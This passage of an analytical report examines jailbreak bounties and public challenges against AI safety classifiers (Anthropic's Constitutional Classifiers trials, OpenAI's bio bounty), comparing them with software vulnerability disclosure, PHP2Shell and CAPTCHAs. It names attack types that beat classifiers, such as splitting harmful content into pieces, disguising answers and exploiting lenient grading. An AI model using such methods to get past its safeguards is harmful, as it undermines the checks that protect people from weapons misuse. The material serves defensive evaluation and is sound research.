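The forum study can't isolate the effect of an announcement either, because people could have learned that the safeguards were strong by encountering them. Hughes and colleagues recorded how discussion changed over months and years but didn't compare these changes with the dates when companies described their defences. Several developers could pool daily counts of suspicious accounts around those dates to see whether attackers moved from one company to another. Researchers would still have to rely on forum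 posts and black-market prices to study people who moved to a model on their own computer.

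## Public challenges and bug bounties

A developer can study attackers by inviting them to a private bug bounty, where it picks the participants, or to a public challenge open to anyone. In both cases, it decides when the attacks happen and can run them on a test system before anyone relies on the safeguard. In the earlier example of an announced safeguard that faced 400 attempts a day, repairs cut losses from 8 a day to 2 by day 40. If those 40 days had been a contest before release, the safeguard's daily losses at release would have been no higher than those of the unannounced safeguard.

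The developer benefits only if it learns what the attackers did. When people attack a chatbot on the developer's own computers, the logs record every prompt. But the developer can't tell from the logs which of several hundred thousand conversations matter, or how long someone worked on a method before it succeeded, so it needs participants to report their results. If someone finds a working jailbreak and doesn't report it, they have gained practice, and the developer may wrongly conclude that nobody broke its safeguard.

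### Anthropic's private trial

Anthropic tested Constitutional Classifiers in both a private and a public contest. For the private one, it chose 405 people from 800 applications based on their experience, free time and ethical judgement. Anthropic described the system's design to them in advance. Participants then spent about two months trying to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

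Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many answers contained at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give. They learned which answers met this threshold and could usually try once more, which is more help than a criminal would get.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six at the half-detail standard. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained more than five. One report had seemed to contain all ten, but a software fault had let a little text through after the classifier flagged it. Anthropic might not have found that fault by testing the classifier on its own.

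Many of the best reports exploited the grading, which gave long, rambling answers points for mentioning the expected topics. Anthropic thought many of these answers were much less useful than an unprotected model's.

Anthropic usually gives the total effort as more than 3,000 hours. Its best estimate from the logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It warned that the method may overestimate the hours because it relies on participants' own reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all.

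The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. No one could break a safeguard that refused everything, so the private trial was weak evidence that a usable version would resist attacks.

### The public demo

Anthropic reduced the false alarms and then ran a public demo from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. VentureBeat reported on the first day that a fault in the interface let people, including Pliny the Liberator, move up a level without jailbreaking the model.

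The classifiers held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants (one of them a two-person team) passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that the team had used a universal jailbreak. It called another participant's method borderline because it needed substantial changes for some questions and, for the last one, needed parts of the answer. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the other two passed with several different jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

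The two trials differed in almost every respect:

| | Private trial | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About two months | One week |
| People counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Hours per week | About 350 | About 3,700 |
| Classifiers | Prototype with very frequent false alarms | Newer version for chemical weapons |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
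| Rewards | Up to $15,000 per report from the start | None at first, then prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 |
| Publicity | Invited participants only | Open to anybody, with press coverage |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

People spent about ten times as many hours per week on the demo as on the private trial, or about seven times as many if the estimate of 4,720 hours is right. The demo had nearly twice as many people, but most of the difference came from the time each person spent, which averaged about 11 hours in the week, compared with about 2 hours a week in the private trial. The demo's average covers only people who passed at least one question. Including everybody who tried it would lower the average to roughly 45 minutes.

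Publicity doesn't explain all of this. A one-week deadline concentrates effort even in a private contest, and interest in the demo would probably have faded if it had run for two months. But open competition made attackers' effort cheaper for Anthropic, which spent roughly $15 per hour of attack on the demo and between $20 and $32 on the private trial, where it also paid for partial results.

Luck could explain just as well as ability why the public found a weakness that the invited experts didn't. If universal jailbreaks turn up at random, on average once in every 3,700 hours of work, the private trial would have had about a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours.

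Anthropic pointed out that the demo was also easier to break than a real product, for two reasons. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a criminal would have to find out by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal use it could have investigated repeat offenders and repaired weaknesses as they appeared. So the contest measured how long a fixed defence lasts but not the speed of repair, which mattered so much in the earlier examples.

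### How people reacted

The demo offered no prize money for its first two days, and VentureBeat reported criticism from X users on the day it opened. On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It later added prizes for the other two people who had passed every level. Someone first passed all eight levels three days after the offer. The money may have helped, but participants had also had three more days to learn what worked.

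The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed by the goal Anthropic had set. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap.

After running into the interface fault, Pliny called for Anthropic to publish the more than 300,000 conversations it was collecting from volunteers, according to Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*. Publishing the data would have helped other developers train their own classifiers, but it would also have given attackers a large collection of attempts, some of them successful. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the podcast in which Pliny told the story, describes him as having turned the challenge down, which would mean that the best-known hobbyist jailbreaker largely did not take part.

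Some winners were happier with the challenge, including Salia Asanova, who was on the team with the universal jailbreak. She told HackerOne that the challenge had shown a high return on investment for collaborative work. HackerOne runs bounties as a business, so it had a strong incentive to publish her comment.

In May 2025, Anthropic returned to an invitation-only bounty, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it hadn't yet released (Anthropic, 2025). It explained that limiting the number of participants would let it give them timely feedback. When that round ended, it also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media and public forums. This let it learn about attacks from people who would never join a bounty.

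### The January 2026 classifiers

Later testing found two broad types of attack that worked on the 2025 design. One split harmful content into pieces, and the other disguised the model's answer. The design used separate classifiers for the question and the answer, so a disguised answer could look harmless by itself. Anthropic replaced them with a single classifier that reads the answer alongside the question. Some of the most successful methods in the public demo had also relied on disguise, so the demo may have contributed to the redesign, although Anthropic credits additional testing without naming the demo.

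Reading both sides together used about 50% more computing power. To bring this down, Anthropic added a first check that uses little computing power and sends only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity as it writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

Anthropic put four designs through its bounty programme. It counted a break as high-risk if one attack got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

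| Design | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

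Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final design and found one high-risk break, which took 30 hours to find. Anthropic says this design adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the version it described in early 2025. The refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05% over the same period.

The drop in cost is much better established than the gain in strength. At the oldest design's rate of breaks, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none, which is moderate evidence of improvement. At the single classifier's rate, the chance of one or none would have been about 48%, so the bounty provides little evidence of a difference between the final design and the single classifier. Anthropic had also raised its top reward to $35,000 and given participants practice questions with marking guides.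 If this made them better attackers, the figures understate the final design's strength.

Anthropic tested the final design on real traffic in December 2025, almost ten months after the demo closed, though it had already used some of the other designs in production by then. Even so, redesigning a classifier is a much slower repair than the daily updates in Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical safety case.

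### OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened for applications on 23 April. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer five questions on biological safety without setting off its moderation system. The bounty covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, a coding application. Participants had to pass vetting and sign a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could decide whether to pay for a partial success. In its earlier bounty for GPT-5, OpenAI had offered the same top prize for ten questions, plus $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answered using several jailbreaks.

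Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that commenters on the technology forum Hacker News were mostly critical. They objected that participants couldn't talk about their work and had no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission. Many also thought the prize was small for such a rich company, and some compared the arrangement to unpaid work, since everybody except the winner might get nothing. The confidentiality agreement put off one person with relevant interests. Another commenter, though, expected somebody to win because $25,000 is a lot of money to an amateur.

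Professionals might not bother to enter because the expected pay is low. As a rough estimate, suppose 100 equally skilled people enter and there is an even chance that somebody wins. Each can expect $125 on average. If they each work 16 hours, about the average for Anthropic's private trial, that is less than $8 an hour. Every additional entrant competes for the same prize, so publicity that attracts more people also gives each of them less reason to work hard. Vetting reduces the number of entrants and so gives those admitted more reason to work hard, but it may exclude somebody who would have found the break.

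Some commenters suspected that the contest was a publicity exercise. If poor terms kept capable people away, OpenAI could still say that it had offered a reward and nobody had broken the model. There is no evidence that OpenAI intended this. The worry is still reasonable, because an outsider who hears only that nobody broke a model can't tell whether the model was hard to break or few capable people tried.

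On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. It kept the vetting and the confidentiality agreement. OpenAI gave no results for GPT-5.5 in the announcement and didn't explain the increase, so it is unclear whether it was responding to its critics or to a shortage of useful reports.

### The music industry's challenge

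An older contest went wrong after the attackers succeeded. In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music companies and their partners, invited the public to break six technologies for controlling copies of songs. Four were watermarks, inaudible changes to a recording that a music player could detect. Craver, McGregor and colleagues describe in *Reading Between the Lines* how a team mainly from Princeton and Rice universities took up the challenge.

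Entrants had about three weeks and received no documentation of how the watermarks worked. They could send an altered song to an automated checker, which reported whether the watermark was gone and the song still sounded right. The team noted that SDMI gave out less information in every part of the contest than a real pirate would have. For one of the other two technologies, SDMI provided no music, which made analysis impossible. The rules also barred at least one approach that a pirate could have tried.

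The checker confirmed successful attacks on all four watermarks. But SDMI had received only finished songs, and the team had done its work on its own computers. Without an explanation from the team, SDMI would have had to work out what had gone wrong. SDMI offered a small cash payment to successful entrants who gave up the right to discuss their findings. The team declined so that it could publish.

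In April 2001, shortly before the team was to present its paper at a workshop, a lawyer for both SDMI and the Recording Industry Association of America wrote to Edward Felten, a Princeton professor on the team (Oppenheim, 2001, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*). According to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, Oppenheim warned that disclosing anything learned from the challenge would exceed its terms and could expose the researchers to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts ways of getting around copy protection.

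Felten withdrew the paper and told the workshop that the two organisations and a watermark company, Verance, had threatened to sue (Felten, 2001). Oppenheim then announced that SDMI had never intended to take legal action, a claim that was hard to reconcile with the letter, according to eWeek's *Sound and Fury*. By then, somebody had leaked the letter, and at least one website had posted the full paper. In June, the researchers went to court to establish their right to publish, represented by the digital rights group EFF. They presented the paper at a security conference that year, but IT World Canada reported that Felten considered this only a partial victory because he expected the industry to keep trying.

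The weaknesses became public anyway, and SDMI had alienated people who could have helped repair them. Anyone considering a later challenge could also see that success might lead to a lawsuit. A developer that treats winners this way will probably receive fewer reports next time, even if just as many people attack.

### What surviving a challenge proves

Computerworld's *SDMI attempts to quash researcher's findings* reported that only two groups claimed to have broken the watermarks. If the challenge's terms had deterred both groups, SDMI could truthfully have announced that its watermarks had survived three weeks of public attack, even though they would have been just as weak.

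Even with capable entrants, a clean result leaves a lot of room for bad news. Suppose breaks occur at random at a steady rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in H hours is

e^(−λH)

which falls to 5% when λH is about 3. A challenge with no breaks in H hours is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate as high as 3/H. For 3,000 hours, that is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of work. If the public then attacked at the pace of Anthropic's demo, it would find one in about two days. The 1,000 hours of testing that Anthropic cited for Fable 5 would rule out only rates above about one per 330 hours.

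This calculation treats all hours as equal, which overstates how thoroughly short contests test a safeguard. Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks they found in the oldest of Anthropic's designs, and the one found in the single-classifier design took 100 hours. The people counted in the public demo spent an average of about 11 hours each. A hundred people who each give up after ten hours may miss a weakness that one of them would have found in 100 hours, even though together they spend ten times as long.

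Bounty results also depend on who is attacking, so they can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts against Anthropic's design with a small classifier followed by a large one, and none found a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a great deal of effort, as Anthropic mentions in a footnote.

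Rewards affect when people stop looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledged that participants in its private trial got paid once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful jailbreak. A criminal who needed complete instructions would keep looking. A prize of $20,000 or $50,000 attracts reports only from people who can't get more for the jailbreak elsewhere, or who wouldn't sell it to a criminal.

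A successful attack in a public challenge can also mislead people, because getting past a classifier may make the model's answers worse. When Anthropic tested two of the newer attacks on Claude Opus 4 using a set of hard science questions, the model's score fell from about 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. But the gap between the two scores worried Anthropic, because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce performance less.

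Developers could make these results easier to interpret by randomly assigning some participants to an older system with a known universal jailbreak, without telling them which system they had. If nobody broke the older system either, the failure to break the new one would be very little evidence that it is secure.

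## How attacks followed the disclosure of software flaws

Software security has the best measurements of how attackers react to publicity. Databases record the day each flaw became public, and security companies log attacks on millions of computers, so researchers can count attacks before and after that day. They are measuring the effect of announcing a weakness, which corresponds to telling people where an AI safeguard fails. Their results apply less directly to a developer who announces only that a safeguard exists or did well in tests.

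### Fourteen decoy computers

Arora and colleagues studied traffic recorded by 14 honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract attacks. Nobody had a legitimate reason to contact these machines, so attacks were easy to pick out. The researchers chose 328 known flaws at random from a public database and searched nine weeks of traffic, spread between November 2002 and December 2003, for attempts to exploit them. They found attempts against only 44 of the flaws.

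The researchers classed a flaw as secret until somebody published it, as published until the software's maker released a patch (a repair for the faulty code), and as patched after that. Because they worked from recordings, they could later recognise attacks made while a flaw was still secret.

In the simplest comparison, which used flaws that stayed secret as a control group, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks a day per computer. Releasing a patch for a published flaw then reduced attacks by 0.48 a day. Releasing a patch for a secret flaw, which makes the flaw public at the same time, added about 0.25.

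The result for patching a published flaw isn't reliable. A second analysis, which compared each flaw only with itself, found more attacks on patched flaws than on published flaws without a patch, but a third, which adjusted for the time since each event, found fewer. Secret flaws had the fewest attacks in all three analyses. In the third, attacks jumped as soon as a maker patched a secret flaw and then gradually declined.

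Patches can attract attacks because anyone who has the old and new versions of a program can compare them to find the flaw. Computers whose owners haven't installed the patch still have that flaw. In the honeypot data, the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but 16 days after if there was one. Arora and colleagues concluded that patches help attackers build their tools faster. The difference could also arise because software makers are quickest to patch the flaws that attackers want most.

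All of these estimates are rough because they rest on only 44 attacked flaws. Honeypots also record attempted attacks but don't measure how much damage those attacks would have done to real users, and they tend to catch crude attacks more often than sophisticated ones.

### Attacks before disclosure

An attacker who knows a secret flaw has good reason to save it for chosen targets, so researchers' decoy computers are seldom attacked this way. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, searched for these attacks in records from 11 million real computers running Symantec's security software. They listed malicious files known to exploit flaws that were already public, then checked when each file had first appeared on any of the computers. If a file appeared before the flaw it exploited became public, somebody had been using that flaw in secret.

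Researchers found 18 software flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Nobody had previously known about the early attacks on 11 of them. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure and averaged 312 days. Dumitraș, in *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks*, gives a median of eight months and describes the durations as lower bounds, because attackers may have used the flaws before the first recorded use.

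For 15 of the 18 flaws, these attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The exceptions included the Conficker worm, which infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anybody detected it.

After disclosure, the number of different malicious files exploiting these flaws grew by between 183 and 85,000 a day. Bilge and Dumitras describe this as an increase in the volume of attacks of up to 100,000 times. But a criminal can produce many different files by repackaging the same attack. The researchers doubted that this alone could explain such a large rise and thought other criminals were copying exploits that had already worked.

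The 100,000-fold figure probably exaggerates the effect of disclosure for two other reasons. The search could find an early file only if Symantec's software later detected it, so it would miss a file that an attacker used on a few computers and then discarded. An attack that is already growing is also more likely to attract attention, which may lead to the disclosure, so some of the rise might have happened even if nobody had published the flaw.

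### Publishing at once or holding back

Full disclosure means publishing a flaw as soon as it is found, whether or not a fix exists. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws whose details had a more limited release. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack and made attacks spread faster and reach a larger share of the target population. But the total number of attacks was about the same.

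The effect was stronger when people were reporting many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may concentrate on these busy periods because security staff are overloaded. If AI tools lead people to report more flaws, busy periods will become more common and full disclosure could do more harm.

The same two researchers had found a similar pattern in an earlier study, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), which used security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. They reported that immediate disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread slightly more widely, but slightly reduced their total number. Defenders may react sooner to a public flaw and so prevent some of the later attacks.

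### Why the results can all be right

The three main studies seem to disagree about whether disclosure increases attacks, but they counted different things and made different comparisons:

| Study | What it counted | What it compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Attempts on 14 decoys | Secret, published and patched flaws | More attempts once a flaw is public |
| Bilge and Dumitras | Different malicious files on real computers | 18 flaws before and after disclosure | Up to 100,000 times as many |
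| Mitra and Ransbotham | Attacks on reported flaws | Full disclosure and limited disclosure | Earlier and wider attacks, similar total |

The first two studies compared public flaws with secret ones. Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of reporting a flaw, so their comparison would miss any increase in attacks that follows both. Together, the studies suggest that making a flaw public attracts attackers, and that publishing it without waiting brings them sooner.

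Earlier attacks can do more damage even if their number stays the same. Suppose a flaw will attract 1,000 attempts on randomly chosen computers. The patch comes out on day 30, and the share of computers without it then halves every 55 days, the pace implied by the patching figures that Allodi and colleagues cite. If all the attempts come on day 10, they all reach vulnerable computers. If they come on day 85, half of the computers have the patch and only 500 can succeed. Full disclosure could therefore double the number of successful attacks without adding any attempts. It could also lead the maker to release the patch sooner, which is the main argument in its favour.

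### How the timing has changed

Attackers now move much faster than they did when the honeypots were running. Google measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

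The average can be negative even when most patches come before the attacks. For example, it is −7 days if attackers exploit four flaws five days after the patch and a fifth 55 days before it. Mandiant (2026), Google's security consultancy, drew the report's metrics from its investigations of targeted attacks, so they may overrepresent skilled attackers who use secret flaws.

Such averages leave out most flaws, which have no known attacks. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) counts 146 newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. Those 146 were only 0.8% of the severe flaws disclosed that year. For flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, the median time from publication to listing fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. These times include any delay in confirming an attack and adding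 the flaw to the list, so the attacks may have started sooner.

AI can't explain most of the decline in Google's average, which had already fallen from 63 days to −1 by 2024, when models were much worse at writing exploits. AI could still have a large effect from now on, by making it possible to exploit flaws that experts had dismissed as harmless.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, and that its maintainers left them unfixed because nobody seemed able to exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the maintainers as a small team. In early August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over servers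 running PHP.

A small group then worked on a repair in secret for about ten weeks. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the repair required changes to about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code. On 20 October, the day before the planned release, the flaws' reference numbers appeared on forums, and Calif published a video of its working exploit by mistake. The next morning, the software supplier Chainguard released packages that already contained the repair, so attackers could compare the repaired code with the old code.

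The official patches came out later that day. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) told all PHP users to update immediately, because the two flaws could let a stranger run code on a server under certain conditions.

At least one attacker may have known about the flaws before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attacker could have heard about the secret work or found the flaws independently. Decoys run by the security company OffSeq received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the patches. By the end of the first 48 hours, they had received such requests from only nine internet addresses, according to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026).

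The much larger wave came shortly after the patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By 28 October, decoys run by another security company had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses, according to GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026). Only two of these attempts succeeded, both from the same address on 28 October. GreyNoise's main count started on 21 October, so it can't separate the effect of the leak from the effect of the patches.

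Few of the attempts succeeded, so a count of attempts can be misleading. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, reported on 23 October that most of the publicly available exploits worked only under laboratory conditions. An expert at the security company VulnCheck called many of them "garbage and nonfunctional". VulnCheck had found a way past the main obstacle but said the work was far from trivial. AI had helped specialists build a working attack, but even after a week of intense publicity, not everyone who was trying could do the same.

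Marcus Hutchins, a security expert at Expel, told Greig that some companies used "exploitation" to mean skilled attackers breaking into chosen targets, while others used it to mean crowds of people running tools that didn't work. Decoys are better at detecting the crowds than the skilled attackers. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and had hit targets in four countries. If that report is right, a few dozen successful break-ins may have mattered more than 200,000 failed attempts.

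Slow installation of the repair probably left servers exposed for much longer than the leak did. On 22 October, more than 41 million PHP services on the internet were still running affected versions, and about 1 million had the repair. Somebody had also built a scanner to find vulnerable servers, so attackers could prepare lists of targets while they waited for a better exploit.

The October repair was also incomplete, which led to one of the seven additional critical flaws that PHP's maintainers patched in November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw then reopened the same route of attack (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

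By December, people were arguing over whether the security industry had overreacted, a dispute that *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discusses. The small number of known break-ins can't settle the question, because the alarm may have persuaded important sites to patch or go offline before anyone had a reliable exploit.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's argument

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against applying conclusions from software security to their own field. OpenAI had recently delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Critics of the delay used arguments familiar from debates about disclosing software flaws. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a version of the model to show that withholding it was futile.

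Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often improves security. Makers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding a flaw on their own, so publication helps them less. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research meets these conditions less often, and that publishing it would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

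Their main reason was that AI misuse often exploits people's habits. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. No patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and a society where people trusted no voices would have its own problems.

That reason doesn't apply directly to a safety classifier, which runs on the developer's own servers. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing about the publication of AI research in general, say it helps defenders if one organisation can impose a repair centrally. But they also ask whether a superficial change can remove the weakness or whether it is part of the system's basic design, which is the harder question for classifiers.

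### Patches and classifier updates

A patch to ordinary software can remove a fault completely. If a program doesn't check the length of a message, its maker can add the check, and every attack that depends on the missing check will then fail. A classifier has no single faulty line to fix. Its developer can train it on examples of a new jailbreak, but this only lowers the chance that similar prompts will get through, and may also make the classifier block more harmless requests.

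Shevlane and Dafoe give an example of how retraining can work. Researchers built a model called Grover that wrote fake news, along with a detector for such articles. The detector had more trouble when the researchers kept only the articles that got past it, but it recovered after they trained it on many of these. A classifier may similarly recover from a new kind of jailbreak if its developer has enough examples, though it would need more examples for the next new kind.

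The PHP repairs show that the contrast isn't absolute, since a patch can also miss part of a problem. Installation is where the two differ most:

| | Patch for software on other people's computers | Update to a classifier on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who installs it | Every owner or supplier | The developer |
| When everybody has it | Often after months | As soon as the developer switches it on |
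| How attackers can study the change | By comparing the old and new code | By sending prompts and watching the replies |
| Where the old weakness remains | On every unpatched computer | On other models that share it |
| What may still work afterwards | Attacks on anything the patch missed | Reworded or disguised versions of the jailbreak |

Arora and colleagues saw attacks jump after patches, an effect that depends on some computers still running the old code. An attacker who works out what a classifier update changed learns about a weakness that the developer has already reduced everywhere, so a similar jump is unlikely when a chatbot's developer describes a repair after making it. Attacks could still jump against a competitor's chatbot with the same weakness, or against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

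If the share of unpatched computers halves every 55 days, the average computer remains vulnerable for about 79 days after the patch comes out (55 ÷ ln 2). A classifier update is installed centrally, so one that worked completely could take about 79 days longer to prepare than a patch without leaving users exposed for longer on average.

An incomplete update would gradually lose that advantage. Suppose the developer and the software maker release their fixes on the same day, but a fifth of attempts on the classifier still work because attackers can reword the jailbreak. Each day would then add the equivalent of a fifth of a day of full exposure. After about 13 months, the total exposure would equal the 79 days for the software patch, and it would keep growing until the developer found a better fix.

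Speed is harder to compare, because Google and Rapid7 publish figures for software but there are no similar figures for classifiers. The PHP repair took ten weeks to prepare, so a developer that retrained a classifier within a few days would be much faster. The useful figure would be the time from the first report of a jailbreak until most reworded versions of it stopped working.

### Whether attackers would have found it anyway

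Publishing a weakness does less harm if attackers already know it. The software evidence on whether they do is mixed. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had been using for months before disclosure. But most of those flaws had few known attacks until they became public, and the PHP bugs had been in the code for more than a decade with no known attacks before October 2026.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the information but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Publishing a finished exploit enlarges this group because beginners can run it. The group is also larger when only a few experts could have made the discovery, because even most skilled people couldn't have made it themselves.

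A working universal jailbreak for a strong model could do both. Finding one can take an expert many hours, but copying the prompt takes very little skill. Publishing one before the developer fixes the weakness therefore becomes more harmful as safeguards improve.

Developers could use Bilge and Dumitras's method to measure how often attackers know about a jailbreak before it is reported. After receiving a report, a developer could search its stored conversations for earlier uses of the same technique. If other accounts had often been using the reported techniques for weeks, keeping reports secret would protect less than it seemed to. If the reporter was nearly always the first to use the technique, early publication would give attackers a technique they didn't have.

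## CAPTCHAs, a safeguard designed to be public

The inventors of CAPTCHA puzzles published their whole design and hoped somebody would break it, whereas PHP's maintainers kept two flaws secret for ten weeks while they worked on a fix.

*Up to the Challenge* (Robinson, 2002) describes a conference call in September 2000 in which Yahoo's chief scientist, Udi Manber, asked computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University for help. Programs called bots were advertising in Yahoo's chat rooms and signing up for hundreds of free e-mail accounts to send spam. Manuel Blum, a Carnegie Mellon professor, and his student Luis von Ahn proposed a test that a computer could set and mark but couldn't pass. Yahoo added such a test to its registration page, where new users had to type a distorted word.

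### What had to be public

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart". In *Telling Humans and Computers Apart Automatically*, von Ahn, Blum and Langford (2004) explain that "public" refers to the test's code and data. Writing a program that passes should be difficult even for somebody who knows exactly how the test works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle with a very small key, since the only secret is the random input behind each puzzle. That input is new every time, so learning it for one puzzle doesn't help with the next.

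Making the data public rules out some obvious designs. One early test, PIX, showed six pictures of the same object and asked what it was. If the picture database is public, a program can look up the answer, so PIX has to distort each picture at random before showing it. Keeping the database secret would also have stopped the lookup, but the inventors didn't allow that, because anybody who got hold of the database could pass the test without being any better at recognising pictures.

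Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues gave a formal definition in *CAPTCHA*, their 2003 paper. A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if

- at least a share α of people pass it with a probability above β, and
- any program that passes it with a probability above η can be used to solve a hard AI problem.

A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution is difficult to find. For example, a CAPTCHA might require that 95% of people (α) pass more than nine times in ten (β) and that no known program pass more than one time in ten (η).

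People don't have to be much better than programs at a single puzzle, because a website can set several in a row. A program that passes one puzzle 10% of the time passes two in a row only 1% of the time.

### The win-win argument

Von Ahn told Robinson, "We want people to break our Captchas". He and his colleagues believed that a CAPTCHA would do some good whether or not it held. The argument goes like this:

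1. Any program that passes the test often enough can be used to solve a hard AI problem.
2. A solution to that problem would be useful for other purposes.
3. Therefore, either no program passes and the test keeps bots out, or one does and AI has made useful progress.

The first premise fails if attackers can pass the test without solving the AI problem behind it. *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs* describes a way to do this for Asirra, a later test, and says it didn't depend on any advance in image recognition. An attacker can also hire people to solve the puzzles, and AI researchers learn nothing from that.

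Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that the second premise depends on the choice of problem. They gave the example of factoring large numbers, where a faster method would mainly help break codes. Reading distorted text seemed a better choice because the same skill could help computers read old or damaged documents.

The argument also holds only if whoever breaks the test publishes the method. Academics usually do, but a spammer with a working program has good reason to keep it secret. If the spammer does so, the website loses its protection, possibly without its operators knowing, and AI researchers gain nothing.

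Even when a break is published, it helps some people and hurts others. After two researchers broke Yahoo's test, Blum told Robinson that he was impressed and grateful. Manber said it was nice from an academic point of view, but at Yahoo it meant "there's more work to be done". Yahoo's users, who would have received any extra spam, weren't part of the bargain.

An AI developer is better off than Yahoo was, because it can use what it learns from a jailbreak to improve its own classifier. But anyone harmed by misuse in the meantime is in much the same position as Yahoo's users were.

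### Gimpy and Asirra

Yahoo's puzzle was the easy version of a test called Gimpy. It showed one distorted word against a cluttered background, while the hard version showed about seven overlapping words, of which users had to identify three. Henry Baird and Monica Chew modified ordinary text-reading software so that it solved Gimpy about 20% of the time. Their program always solved the same puzzles, so leaving those out would have stopped it.

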